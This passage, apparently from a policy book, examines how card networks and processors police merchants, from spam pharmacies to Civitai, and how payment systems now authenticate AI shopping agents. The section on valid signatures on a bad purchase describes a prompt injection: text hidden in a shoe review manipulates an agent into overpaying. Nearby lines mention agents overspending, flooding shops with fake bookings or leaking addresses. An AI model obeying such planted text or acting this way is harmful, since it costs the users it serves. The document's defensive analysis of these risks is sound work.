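An acquirer is responsible to Visa for its merchants and must include the relevant rules in its contract with each of them. Often a payment processor such as Stripe signs up the merchants and passes their payments to an acquirer, in which case the acquirer may pass Visa's rules to Stripe, which passes them to the shop. The acquirer and the processor can each be stricter than the company above them, and have reason to be, because a single risky shop earns them little.

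The acquirer also risks its own money, because cardholders can dispute a charge months later and the acquirer pays if the merchant has disappeared by then. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless* how acquirers protect themselves. An ordinary shop might pay under 2% of each sale in fees, while a risky online merchant can pay 10% or more. The acquirer also commonly holds back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. With sales of $2 million a month and a 180-day holdback, a merchant would have about $1.2 million held by its acquirer and could lose all of it if someone showed that the business was criminal.

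Visa watches for trouble mainly by counting complaints. The fact sheet that Visa (2025) issued for its Acquirer Monitoring Program defines a monthly ratio for purchases made without a physical card, most of which are online:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

Since April 2026, Visa has classed a merchant in the United States, Canada, the EU or the Asia-Pacific region as "excessive" if its ratio is at least 1.5% and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. Visa is stricter with acquirers. It acts once the combined ratio for all of an acquirer's merchants reaches 0.5%, and charges more from 0.7%.

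Suppose a ticket seller takes 100,000 online Visa payments in a month and has 600 fraud reports and 1,000 disputes. Its ratio is 1,600 ÷ 100,000, or 1.6%, which is over both merchant limits. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program VAMP*, a help page from the processor Checkout.com, lists a fee of $8 for each report or dispute. That comes to $12,800 for the month, unless this is the seller's first breach in a year.

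A small acquirer might suffer more than the seller. If its other merchants have 4,000 cases in a million payments, their ratio is 0.4%, which is below the acquirer's limit. Adding the ticket seller raises the ratio to 5,600 ÷ 1,100,000, or 0.51%, which puts the acquirer over the limit. PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025) lists the fee at that level as $4 a case, so the acquirer could owe up to $22,400 a month because of one customer. It therefore has good reason to drop the ticket seller well before the seller reaches 1.5%.

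The ratio works well against merchants who cheat their customers but badly against those whose customers get what they wanted, because someone who orders counterfeit Viagra and receives it is unlikely to call the bank. It can also miss merchants who do cheat. A seller with 1,400 complaints in 10,000 payments has a ratio of 14% but stays below the minimum of 1,500 cases, so only the acquirer's own limit gives anyone a reason to act. Dishonest sellers can also keep their ratio down deliberately. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier research on sellers of fake antivirus software who handled refund requests in a way that kept disputes just below the level that would draw attention.

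An acquirer that expels a merchant for fraud, illegal sales or too many disputes has to add it to MATCH, a shared list that Mastercard runs. Other acquirers must check the list before they sign up a merchant. An entry stays for five years and names the owners as well as the business, which makes it harder for them to return under a new company name. Many acquirers treat a listing as a ban, though formally it isn't one. Mastercard doesn't verify the entries, so a merchant who thinks an entry is wrong has to persuade the acquirer that made it.

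### Three banks behind most of the spam

The best evidence that payment pressure can work comes from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues investigated which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web links from spam emails between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and kept those that sold drugs, replica luxury goods or pirated software.

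The researchers found that only 45 "affiliate programmes" were behind 69,002 domain names. A programme supplies the shop pages, the goods and the payment handling, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission, typically 30% to 50% of the sale. The researchers attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 reached card authorisation. For each authorisation, the company that issued their cards told them which acquirer had requested the money.

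Only 13 acquirers appeared in those 76 transactions. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam. That figure is a share of spam, not sales, and it assumes that every site in a programme used the same bank, though the test purchases found only two exceptions.

The banks were a good target because they were hard to replace as well as few in number. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the domain names, but a spammer could buy a new name elsewhere for under a dollar. Computers to host the sites were cheaper still, since criminals rented out hijacked machines in Asia for $5 to $10 per thousand. But Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find any provider, even a disreputable one, that would open a new card account in less than five days, and few banks would knowingly take this sort of customer at all.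 Over four more months of test purchases, many programmes changed banks, but the researchers found only one bank they hadn't already seen.

They proposed that American issuers refuse certain kinds of online charges from the few banks involved, as issuers already did for some gambling. A list of these banks could be updated faster than the sellers could find new banks. Instead, a campaign targeted the sellers' individual accounts.

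### What happened after complaints

In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines, and required acquirers that signed up new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital. In talks that involved the White House's coordinator for intellectual property, brand owners and payment companies had agreed on a complaints procedure. Under it, a brand owner buys something from a suspect site and gives the evidence to the card network. The network finds the site's acquirer and tells it to deal with the merchant or face fines.

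McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, were already buying from these sellers. Over two years they placed 676 orders with 25 drug programmes and 15 software programmes, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints by brand owners, including the accounts concerned. They could then compare what happened after a seller stopped using an account that had drawn a complaint with what happened after an account fell out of use for other reasons.

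| The researchers' next purchase from the seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Nearly all the accounts named in complaints disappeared within 30 days. Most of the sellers reappeared at another bank, but moving was expensive because they probably lost their holdback, often more than $1 million, and couldn't take card payments in the meantime. The test purchase that led to a complaint cost the brand owner a few tens of dollars.

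The table is weaker evidence that complaints put sellers out of business. Purchases from the drug sellers stopped succeeding after 13% of the accounts with complaints and 18% of those without. For the software sellers, the figures were 38% with complaints and 18% without, but the 38% is only 6 of 16 accounts. Some purchases may also have failed because the seller recognised the researchers and turned them away.

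The messages that software sellers wrote to each other are more convincing evidence. One large software maker had targeted every programme, then every new account each one opened. In late November 2011, the programme OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone soon reported on a Russian-language forum that all programmes of this kind had closed. Drug sellers were a larger and richer group, and the complaints against them were less consistent. They protested bitterly ("Visa is burning us with napalm", one spammer wrote), but many carried on.

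Much of the difference came from brand owners' persistence in making complaints. If a seller needs three weeks to open an account and loses it 30 days later, it can take cards for about 30 days in every 51. It can avoid this gap by keeping spare accounts, as the drug programme 33Drugs did at four banks. But if a brand owner pursues each new account, the spares become worthless too, because no bank wants a customer who is sure to bring a complaint.

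Congress had recently considered the Stop Online Piracy Act, which would have widened the authorities' powers over websites. Krebs on Security (2012) wrote that the study suggested brand owners could already do much of this enforcement themselves.

### How the sellers hid

Some sellers tried to keep investigators from buying anything. Fourteen drug programmes telephoned customers before accepting an order. Others asked for a driving licence, a card statement or a prescription, and some blocked cards from banks that investigators had used. These measures lost them sales. After one programme began asking for photo identification, a spammer who worked for it said that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

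Other sellers exploited the complaints procedure. Only a brand's owner could complain about unauthorised sales of its products, so two programmes selling pirated software dropped the complaining company's products and kept selling pirated copies of everything else. Their banks let them. Some drug sellers replaced Viagra with a generic version under its chemical name, hoping trademark law would no longer apply.

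The sellers' most damaging response was to lie about what kind of business they ran. Every card payment carries a code for the type of merchant, and in 2010 almost 90% of the drug purchases had the correct one. After Visa named the pharmacy codes as high-risk, sellers stopped using them. By the last two months of the study, close to 70% of drug purchases carried a false code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through a car rental agency in Spain. Singling out pharmacies had made them harder for the card networks to identify, because it gave them a reason to hide what they sold.

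Investigators now call this transaction laundering, which Recorded Future's *Brand impersonation, online ads, and malicious merchants* describes as processing payments for goods or businesses unknown to the acquirer. It has become a service. According to *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a conference talk, specialist processors built systems that filtered out test purchases but let real customers' orders through.

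Payment pressure also worked less well where the banks were important to Visa. According to an NPR report carried by WUSF (2016), McCoy traced sellers of counterfeit luxury goods and found that 97% led back to three large Chinese banks. When brands complained, the banks closed the accounts, but the same sellers soon reopened, often at the same web address and with the same bank. Visa's fines started at $5,000 and rose to $200,000 for repeat offenders, which are small sums for banks of that size. Visa could have threatened to expel the banks, but they gave it access to an enormous market. Browser makers had a similar problem with Symantec, though they didn't depend on it for income.

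### Pornhub, 2020

Nobody seriously disputed that the counterfeit drug sales broke the rules. Card networks and processors have also acted against websites where most of the material was lawful.

In December 2020 a *New York Times* column by Nicholas Kristof described videos of rape and child sexual abuse on Pornhub, which then let anyone upload videos. Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate. Within a week Mastercard said it had found unlawful material and was ending the use of its cards on the site, and Visa suspended payments while it continued to investigate. Pornhub first restricted uploads to verified users, then took down every video from unverified users, which removed most of the videos on the site.

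The networks were open about this decision and gave a reason that outsiders could judge. The threat also seems to have worked, since campaigners had been making the same accusations for some time and Pornhub had changed far less in response. But the ban affected verified performers who sold lawful videos of themselves there, and none of them had a chance to object.

Mastercard then responded to the episode with a general rule. From October 2021, acquirers had to confirm that adult sites checked the age and identity of everyone who uploaded or appeared in a video, and that they reviewed material before publishing it. 404 Media reported that the American Civil Liberties Union asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard for discriminating against sex workers. The rule does at least describe how a site can comply.

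### Steam and itch.io, July 2025

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter asking payment companies to stop serving Steam and itch.io, two online game shops, because they sold games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Valve, which owns Steam, soon removed many games with incest themes and banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. itch.io hid its adult games, more than 20,000 according to Notebookcheck, from search and browsing. Both shops said they were following their payment processors' requirements.

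In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (1 August 2025), Mastercard denied having evaluated any game or required any restriction on game sites. It said it allowed "all lawful purchases" and only expected merchants to have controls against unlawful ones. Visa also said it didn't moderate what merchants sell.

Valve disputed Mastercard's denial that it had pressured game platforms (Ha, 2025, *Mastercard denies pressuring game platforms, Valve tells a different story*). Valve said Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had dealt with processors and acquirers instead. Valve told the processors that its policy was to sell legal games. They rejected that answer and cited Mastercard's rule 5.12.7, which forbids transactions that are illegal or that Mastercard, in its sole discretion, thinks may damage its goodwill.

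The two accounts are compatible. Mastercard may never have looked at a game, and a processor that had read rule 5.12.7 and seen the campaign may have decided not to take the risk. But Mastercard's statement is still misleading, because the rule clearly covers more than unlawful purchases. Nobody outside the payment chain can tell what Mastercard told the acquirers. Game developers therefore have no one to appeal to, since Mastercard can refer them to the processor and the processor can refer them back to Mastercard's rule.

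itch.io's response shows how much further than the original complaint such pressure can spread. The campaign was about games depicting sexual violence and abuse. itch.io couldn't check thousands of titles in a few days, so it hid all of its adult games, including many that had nothing to do with either, and began restoring the free ones about a week later.

### Civitai, 2025

Civitai is a website where people share AI models that generate images and can pay to use them with the site's own currency, Buzz. Many of the images are pornographic, and 404 Media had repeatedly reported that people used the site to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

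Civitai (2025) said in October that payment processors had told it in January to remove all sexual material or lose card payments. It tried to satisfy them with narrower restrictions. In April it banned images of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* described. The ban covered some lawful fantasies, but at the time Civitai still hosted AI models for generating images of real people, even though these had actual victims. It only made those models harder to find and stopped people from earning money from them.

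The changes weren't enough to keep Civitai's card processor. Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor would leave that Friday, and it left a day early. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, even innocent ones. The company said specialist payment firms required this before they would continue talks. It also cited the Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing intimate images without consent, which President Trump had signed that week. The law would probably have forced some change anyway, but the payment firms set the deadline.

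Civitai expected card payments to return in June, but in October it still had no processor for its main site. The number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, even though they could pay with gift cards or cryptocurrency. Civitai opened a separate site without sexual images, which takes cards through Stripe. A competitor's marketing page, Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), says that in April 2026 Civitai moved its full catalogue, including the sexual material, to a cryptocurrency-only site.

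In its posts about the cut-off, Civitai blamed processors and didn't name a card network. It said that some payment companies treat AI image sites as high-risk if they allow sexual material from users, however well the site moderates it. This is less arbitrary than Civitai made it sound, because a processor can see that someone bought Buzz but can't see the image they spent it on, so it can't tell whether the image is legal. A company that can't check individual sales will tend to ban the whole category.

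The removal made abusive models harder to get, at least for a while. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected it to significantly hamper the making of these images, and a similar site, Tensor.Art, soon restricted the same kinds of model under the same pressure. But users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI tools, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A model is a file that anyone can copy and give away, so payment pressure can remove the profit from distributing it but has little effect on people who aren't trying to make money.

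### Should payment companies decide?

Supporters of this private enforcement can point to its speed and reach. No American court could have closed forty spam programmes that operated largely from abroad, and Pornhub's victims had waited years for someone to act. Payment companies also face legal risks. In July 2022 a federal judge allowed a woman whose abuse as a child had appeared on Pornhub to proceed with her lawsuit against Visa. If a company might have to pay damages for a merchant's conduct, it should presumably be free to refuse that merchant.

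Critics object that two card networks and a few processors can nearly put a merchant out of business by cutting off card payments, even if the merchant has broken no law. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult industry, told 404 Media that Stripe had banned nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in his group's survey. He was especially angry that Stripe meanwhile earned money from AI sites that exploited performers' images. Campaigners have also learned that writing to a card network can achieve more than writing to a legislature. Such pressure is welcome when it targets child abuse, but the next group may use it to try to remove books about abortion or guns.

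The US government has taken up a version of this complaint. On 7 August 2025, six days after Mastercard's statement about games, President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", or refusing people financial services because of their politics, their religion or a lawful business that the provider disfavours for political reasons. The order directed bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" to criticise banks, and to find and penalise institutions that had debanked customers. In October two of the regulators proposed a rule barring their examiners from pressing banks to drop lawful customers. In December one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to several lawful industries between 2020 and 2023, including firearms, oil and adult entertainment.

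The order addressed a real problem. In the 2010s, American officials had pressed banks to avoid lawful businesses such as payday lenders, through a programme called Operation Choke Point. Banks say they close many accounts because of anti-money-laundering rules, which often prevent them from telling the customer why. Critics of the order see a risk that officials will use it to make banks serve the government's friends, which would be another kind of capture.

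The order seems unlikely to settle disputes like Valve's. Its instructions mostly concern bank regulators, whereas Mastercard's own rule 5.12.7 protects the company's reputation, and no regulator asked for it. A processor could also say it refused incest games because of commercial risk, not politics. A narrower reform would help more by requiring a network or processor to tell the merchant which product it objected to, under which rule, and which company had made the decision. Valve could then at least have argued with the right company.

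### Which conditions hold for AI agents

The campaign against pirated software succeeded because one purchase could prove a violation, few banks would take the sellers, and finding a new bank was slow. An operator who uses an AI agent to sell something illegal, such as automated phone scams, might be vulnerable in the same way. An investigator could subscribe to the service, trace the merchant account and complain, as the software maker did.

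Most misconduct by agents is harder to prove with a test purchase than the sale of counterfeit drugs. One purchase can show that a seller ships counterfeit pills, but an agent may overspend its user's budget only once in a thousand orders, so catching it reliably would take thousands of test orders. The victim may also be someone other than the buyer. If an agent floods a restaurant with false bookings, the restaurant can see them, but an investigator who only subscribes to the agent can't.

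There is also no small group of banks to pressure, because a company that sells subscriptions to an ordinary agent can use almost any acquirer. When the agent shops, it pays with its user's card, so the merchant account belongs to a legitimate shop and the acquirer has done nothing wrong. Complaints would then have to go to the card's issuer, and there are thousands of issuers.

Replacing a payment method can also be quick. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) still treats accounts and web traffic as cheap and ways of collecting money as scarce, but it bases this largely on the spam research, which was about sellers. An agent that only spends money can switch to another of its user's cards, or to a new virtual card number, in seconds. Issuers could restore some of the difficulty sellers faced by requiring a deposit from operators of high-volume agents, who would forfeit it if expelled,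 much as a drug seller forfeited its holdback.

Cryptocurrency may also help agents avoid card networks more than it helped spammers or Civitai. The pirated-software sellers who tried Bitcoin failed, and Civitai lost more than half of its buyers, probably in large part because people found the alternatives to cards unfamiliar or inconvenient. Software doesn't have that difficulty, so card networks' power over agents depends more on Denton's reply, that most suppliers still want ordinary money, than it did in these cases.

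The false merchant codes show most clearly how special rules for agents' payments could backfire. Pharmacies used accurate codes until those codes brought extra checks and fines. If payments marked as coming from an agent face lower limits or more refusals, operators will have the same reason to leave the mark off and let the agent pay as a person. Card networks would get more honest marking if marked payments had an advantage, such as fewer wrongful declines or clearer protection when an order goes wrong.

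## Visa and Mastercard programmes that admit shopping agents

Visa and Mastercard set rules for merchants and now also approve some of the AI agents that buy from them. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, and Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets online shops recognise agents that Visa has approved. Both programmes give operators a reason to identify their agents honestly, because many shops block automated visitors and approved agents can get past the block. In April 2026, Kubinec wrote in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* that shopping by agents had seen fairly limited adoption despite great interest from Silicon Valley and Wall Street.

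### From the shopper's request to the bank's decision

Before an AI agent can pay through Visa's programme, Visa must admit the company that operates it. Visa describes three stages: a test system, a certification system and the live system. Visa must approve each move, and connecting to the test system alone takes about ten working days. The company needs a business identifier and must meet Visa's security and compliance requirements. Certification tests whether the company's software works properly with Visa's systems. Visa's description doesn't mention a test of whether the agent buys what people ask for.

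An operator can also join through an "agent enabler", a company that connects to Visa on behalf of several operators. The enabler submits the operator's legal name, website, city, country and contact address, and either a tax or company number or the details of its acquirer. It also manages certification for these operators. Visa still registers each operator itself, but it will depend on enablers for much of what it knows about the smaller operators. Comodo and Symantec got into trouble by relying on partners in a similar way.

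The operator then creates a pair of keys, registers the public key with Visa's agent registry, and keeps the private key to sign the agent's requests.

Maya links her card to the assistant. Visa gives the operator a token, a substitute card number tied to her card and to that operator, so the agent never has to handle the real number. Maya approves her instruction with a passkey, a login key stored on her phone that she unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN.

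The agent visits a shoe shop's website and signs its requests. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, looks up the agent's public key and checks the signature. If Maya has agreed, the agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognise her. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), these may include her email address, phone number or loyalty number.

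When the agent is ready to pay, the operator sends Visa the encrypted purchase instruction and asks for payment credentials. Visa checks the agent's signature against its registry again before releasing the credentials. The shop sends the payment to its acquirer, which passes it through Visa's network to the bank that issued Maya's card. That bank makes the final decision and can decline the payment even though Visa has approved the agent.

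### The signed request

The signatures follow HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web requests that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024 as RFC 9421. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain how Cloudflare checks them for shops and give an example of a signed request. These are its fields:

| Field | What it contains | What it prevents or allows |
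|---|---|---|
| @authority | The shop's web address | Stops anyone reusing the request at another shop |
| @path | The page | Stops anyone reusing it on another page |
| created and expires | Two times | Stops anyone using the request after it expires |
| nonce | A value the agent uses once | Stops anyone sending a copy before it expires |
| keyid | An identifier for the agent's key | Lets the shop find the public key |
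| alg | The signature method, here Ed25519 | Tells the shop how to check the signature |
| tag | Whether the agent is browsing or paying | Stops anyone using a browsing request to pay |

The agent joins these values into a single text, M, and signs it. Ed25519 uses points on an elliptic curve, which one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. In simplified form, everyone knows a starting point B. The operator's private key is a number a, and its public key is the point A = aB. Working out a from A is infeasible as far as anyone has publicly shown. To sign M, the agent's software picks a fresh secret number r and calculates

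R = rB, h = H(R, A, M) and s = r + ha,

where H is a hash function. It sends R and s with the request. The shop calculates h for itself and checks that

sB = R + hA.

This holds for a genuine signature because sB = rB + haB. If anyone changes the page or the expiry time, h changes and the two sides no longer match. Ed25519 is an elliptic-curve scheme, so these signatures may also need replacing if the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in December affect it.

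The nonce and the expiry time together stop someone from copying a valid request and sending it again, which the signature alone can't prevent because it would still be correct. Cloudflare stores recent nonces and rejects any request that reuses one. Without an expiry time, it would have to store every nonce forever. The request in Lohe and Allen's example lasts an hour, so a service that received 1,000 signed requests a second would have to store about 3.6 million nonces at a time. A shorter life would reduce that number but cause more failures when two computers' clocks disagree.

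The signature in the example covers the shop and the page but not the contents of the basket. The agent sends details about the shopper and the payment in separate blocks of data, which it signs with the same key. Legal Context Protocol, an outside project that studied Visa's specification, warns that if extra data is added without its own signature, someone could replace it without the shop noticing.

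Removing an agent should be faster than removing a certificate authority, because shops look up the agent's key in a directory that Visa controls. But Cloudflare keeps copies of keys it has fetched, so it might still recognise an expelled agent until it refreshes its copy. Until then, the agent could keep browsing, but it couldn't get new payment credentials, because Visa does its own check before issuing them.

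### Mastercard's tokens and Google's mandates

Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same kind of signature, and Mastercard keeps its own directory of agents. It differs mainly in how it handles the shopper's limits. According to CoinGecko's comparison of several payment services for agents, Mastercard issues one "agentic token" for each agent, with limits that the user sets in advance. A user could, for instance, allow an agent to buy only groceries or set a monthly maximum. The token is reusable by default but can be restricted to a single use or a limited period. A separate record called Verifiable Intent documents what the user asked for.

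Setting limits in advance suits a weekly grocery order, which would hardly be worth delegating if the shopper had to approve every item. But it also lets the agent make more mistakes before the shopper can step in. If Maya set a monthly limit of $500 and the agent went wrong on the first day, she could lose all of it before she noticed.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with Mastercard, PayPal and dozens of other companies. The protocol focuses on proving what the shopper agreed to. Its original design has three kinds of signed statement, called mandates. An intent mandate records the shopper's conditions for a purchase that the agent may complete alone, such as the type of product, the highest price and a deadline. A cart mandate covers one basket. The shop signs it to promise the goods at that price, and the shopper then signs it to accept. A payment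 mandate shows the card network and the issuer that an agent took part, and whether the shopper was present.

These mandates would help settle some disputes. If Maya signed a cart mandate for size 39 and the shop sent size 42, the shop is at fault, but if she signed for size 42 by mistake, she is. An intent mandate leaves more room for dispute. If she asked for "running shoes under $120", football boots would plainly be outside her instruction, but a $119 pair of running shoes that she dislikes would not be.

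AP2 doesn't replace the card networks' registries, because a shop still has to decide whether to let an unfamiliar agent onto its website before there is any basket to sign. Visa's protocol mostly helps with that decision, and AP2 mostly helps prove what the shopper permitted once the agent has chosen something. The two could work together, although a small shop would probably leave both to its payment processor.

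### What could get an agent expelled

An expulsion rule deters misconduct only if operators know what would trigger it. Visa's page for agent operators explains how to join but gives no grounds for suspension. Those grounds may be in operators' contracts or in Visa's newer rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April. But an operator who reads only the page can't tell whether a single manipulated purchase could end its access, or how many complaints would.

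Visa's older registry of service providers, which lists companies that handle card data or sign up merchants, has a clearer rule for expired validation documents. Visa marks a provider in yellow when its documents expire, marks it in red after 60 days, and removes it after 91. But Visa also reserves the right to remove any provider at its discretion. If the agent registry works the same way, an operator could follow every published rule and still lose access without knowing why.

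Visa already publishes numerical limits on fraud and disputes for merchants, and it could do the same for agents. The limits would have to depend on what the agent buys, because people return clothes more often than train tickets. When Visa expels an operator, it should also say which rule the operator broke and let someone outside the registry team hear an appeal.

### Valid signatures on a bad purchase

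Suppose a website hides a message in a shoe review, telling shopping agents that a particular pair is exactly what their user wants. Maya's agent reads it and pays $118 for shoes worth $40. The purchase passes every check because the operator is a real company, the key is valid, and the price is within the $120 Maya approved for shoes.

Visa's system can't establish that someone manipulated the agent, because the manipulation happened before the agent signed anything. Nguyen and Husain's simulated certificate system had the same weakness. The shop's signature check also can't show which model the operator is running, because the operator can switch models without changing its key.

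Banks know even less about what happened. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on a banking conference in November, notes that a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised. If Maya complains that she asked for running shoes and got football boots, her bank can't settle the complaint with only the price and the name of the shop. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent record and Google's mandates could supply her instruction if the bank receives them.

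The payment checks also cover only the purchase. An agent that buys Maya's shoes properly could still send her home address to a stranger, flood other shops with fake orders it never pays for, or copy a competitor's prices while it browses. Its signature would help a shop trace the operator afterwards, but only if the agent had signed the request.

Spending limits cap the loss from each manipulated purchase even when nobody can detect the manipulation, though they don't make the agent more reliable. If attackers manipulated one purchase in 1,000 (an invented figure), an agent that made a million purchases a month would make 1,000 bad ones. With a limit of $120 per purchase, shoppers could lose at most $120,000 a month. If each bad purchase could use up a $5,000 credit limit, they could lose $5 million.

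### Authorising actions instead of certifying agents

These limits suggest a different way to govern agents, by checking each important action and worrying less about who or what is asking to take it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, June 2026) argues that human institutions already work like this. To prescribe a controlled drug, a doctor needs a valid licence, a verified patient record and a check for dangerous drug interactions, each from a separate source, but nobody monitors the doctor's thoughts.

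Under this model, an agent can plan however it likes, but it has no power to carry out certain high-risk actions by itself. It has to act as a courier:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do to a "governance hub". The hub gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects the evidence from independent sources, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls oracles. Each one checks a single fact and signs the result together with the identifier and an expiry time.
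3. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. If anything is missing, it refuses.
4. If the rule allows the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission. It records the decision in a log that nobody can alter without detection.

One example is an agent that tries to release new software. The rule requires that all tests have passed, that they cover at least 80% of the code, that at least two people have approved the change, and that there are no unresolved comments or serious security holes. The agent can't forge any of this evidence because it doesn't have the oracles' private keys.

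The hub checks the facts again for every action, so its checks still work if the operator switches models. This avoids the main problem with certifying an agent, which is that the agent may change the day after its test. Checking each action also reduces what an attacker gains by manipulating the agent. A hidden message might lead the agent to conclude that the tests have passed, but it can't make the testing system sign a false result.

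A card payment can already work similarly. In AP2, the shop signs the price, the shopper signs the conditions, and the issuer confirms that the account can cover the payment. The agent carries these statements between them. An oracle would make sense for purchases that depend on another fact, such as the buyer's age for alcohol or a valid prescription for medicine.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges the model's limits. The hub can verify that an oracle signed a statement but not that the statement is true, so a break-in at an oracle would be as damaging as the one at DigiNotar. A fact can change between the check and the action. The agent could also request a permitted action for the wrong reason, or split a harmful plan into steps that each look legitimate. The model would still allow the purchase of Maya's overpriced shoes, because no independent source can attest that they're the pair she wanted.

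There is also little evidence that the model works. Salfeld-Nebgen built a working demonstration and described how it would handle software releases and prescriptions, but reported no test against attackers. Although several parties supply the evidence for a request, the hub is still a gatekeeper, because whoever runs it chooses the rule and can refuse a valid request. The log would at least expose a refusal that broke the hub's own rule.

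The argument seems right for rare actions with serious consequences, where a few extra seconds and a few cents don't matter. For a bag of groceries, a spending limit and a right to a refund are enough. Even when actions are checked, identity is still needed so that a hub can block an operator that keeps sending fraudulent requests, and so that shops know whom to pursue when an approved action turns out badly.

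### Chase blocks agents that have a card number

An agent can pay without joining a card network's programme if its user gives it a card number, which it types into the checkout form as a person would. By November 2026, JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents from shopping with card numbers that its customers had given them, while agents were using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

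Chase has a reasonable security argument. A customer who gives an agent a card number can't restrict it to one shop or one purchase, and anyone who breaks into the agent's records can use it too. In September a group of international banks had warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). But an agent filling in a form can look much like a customer using browser autofill, so the block probably misses agents that Chase can't recognise and may mainly affect those that don't try to hide.

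The ban also looks like a bargaining position. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) relayed a report that the bank was negotiating with leading technology companies to let their agents use Chase cards. Chase would approve these agents on its own terms, perhaps with tokens and limits that a typed card number doesn't have. That could be safer for Chase customers, but a small developer without an agreement might be unable to serve them.

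Large American banks are more restrictive about account access. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes how four began turning away agents that used a customer's login. Outside agents can view the accounts but can't transfer money on their own. Restricting transfers more tightly than card purchases is sensible, because a customer can dispute a card purchase more easily than recover a bank transfer.

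The payment company Stripe takes nearly the opposite approach to Chase by offering agents one-time virtual cards. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, an agent can retrieve the card's number and use it at an ordinary checkout. If the number leaks after the purchase, it can't be used again. Stripe can also score each payment for the risk of fraud or a dispute. But merchants complain that these cards count as commercial cards, which cost them more to accept. If the difference were one percentage point, a shop that made $5 profit on a $100 order would lose a fifth of it.

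Virtual cards also make the registries easier to avoid, because a shop that checks only whether a card is valid will accept one from an agent that no network has approved. Operators therefore need another reason to register, and at present the main one is access. Lohe and Allen describe a setting that would let all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other defences against bots. Such access is a strong incentive, but it also gives criminals a reason to steal a registered agent's key.

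Payment companies have started to call these checks "know your agent", after the know-your-customer rules for banks. The checks are meant to give issuers information about the agent as well as the card. American Banker reports that the financial technology company FIS began offering such data to banks in January 2026, but doubts that any one current approach will be enough, because agents, shops and cards all depend on different companies. Ant International, the Singapore company behind the payment service Alipay+, gave feedback on Visa's protocol and backed Google's. If companies like Ant shared their findings about dishonest operators, an operator that Visa expelled could not simply register with Mastercard. They would need a way to correct mistakes, though, because a false report on a shared list would shut an honest operator out everywhere.

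*'Satın al' demenize gerek yok* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Gazete Oksijen, describes fears among retailers and banks that agents will increase fraud and returns. Visa expects signed requests to reduce fraud. It's hard to know who is right without figures for fraud and disputes. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of dispute rates for registered agents, unregistered agents and people buying similar things. Visa and Mastercard could publish one for the agents they can identify. A good place to start collecting the data would be Visa's programme in which issuers test agents' payments with live cards at real shops.

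### Paying with stablecoins

An agent could avoid cards by paying with a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. A protocol called x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, makes this simple for software. The agent requests something from a server, such as a page of data. The server replies with the web's long-neglected status code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer and repeats its request. Once the server, or a company acting for it, has checked the payment, the server sends the data.

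Cards are poorly suited to very small purchases, and an AI agent might make thousands of these in a day. If each card payment cost a fixed ten cents, nobody would use a card to buy a page of data for one cent.

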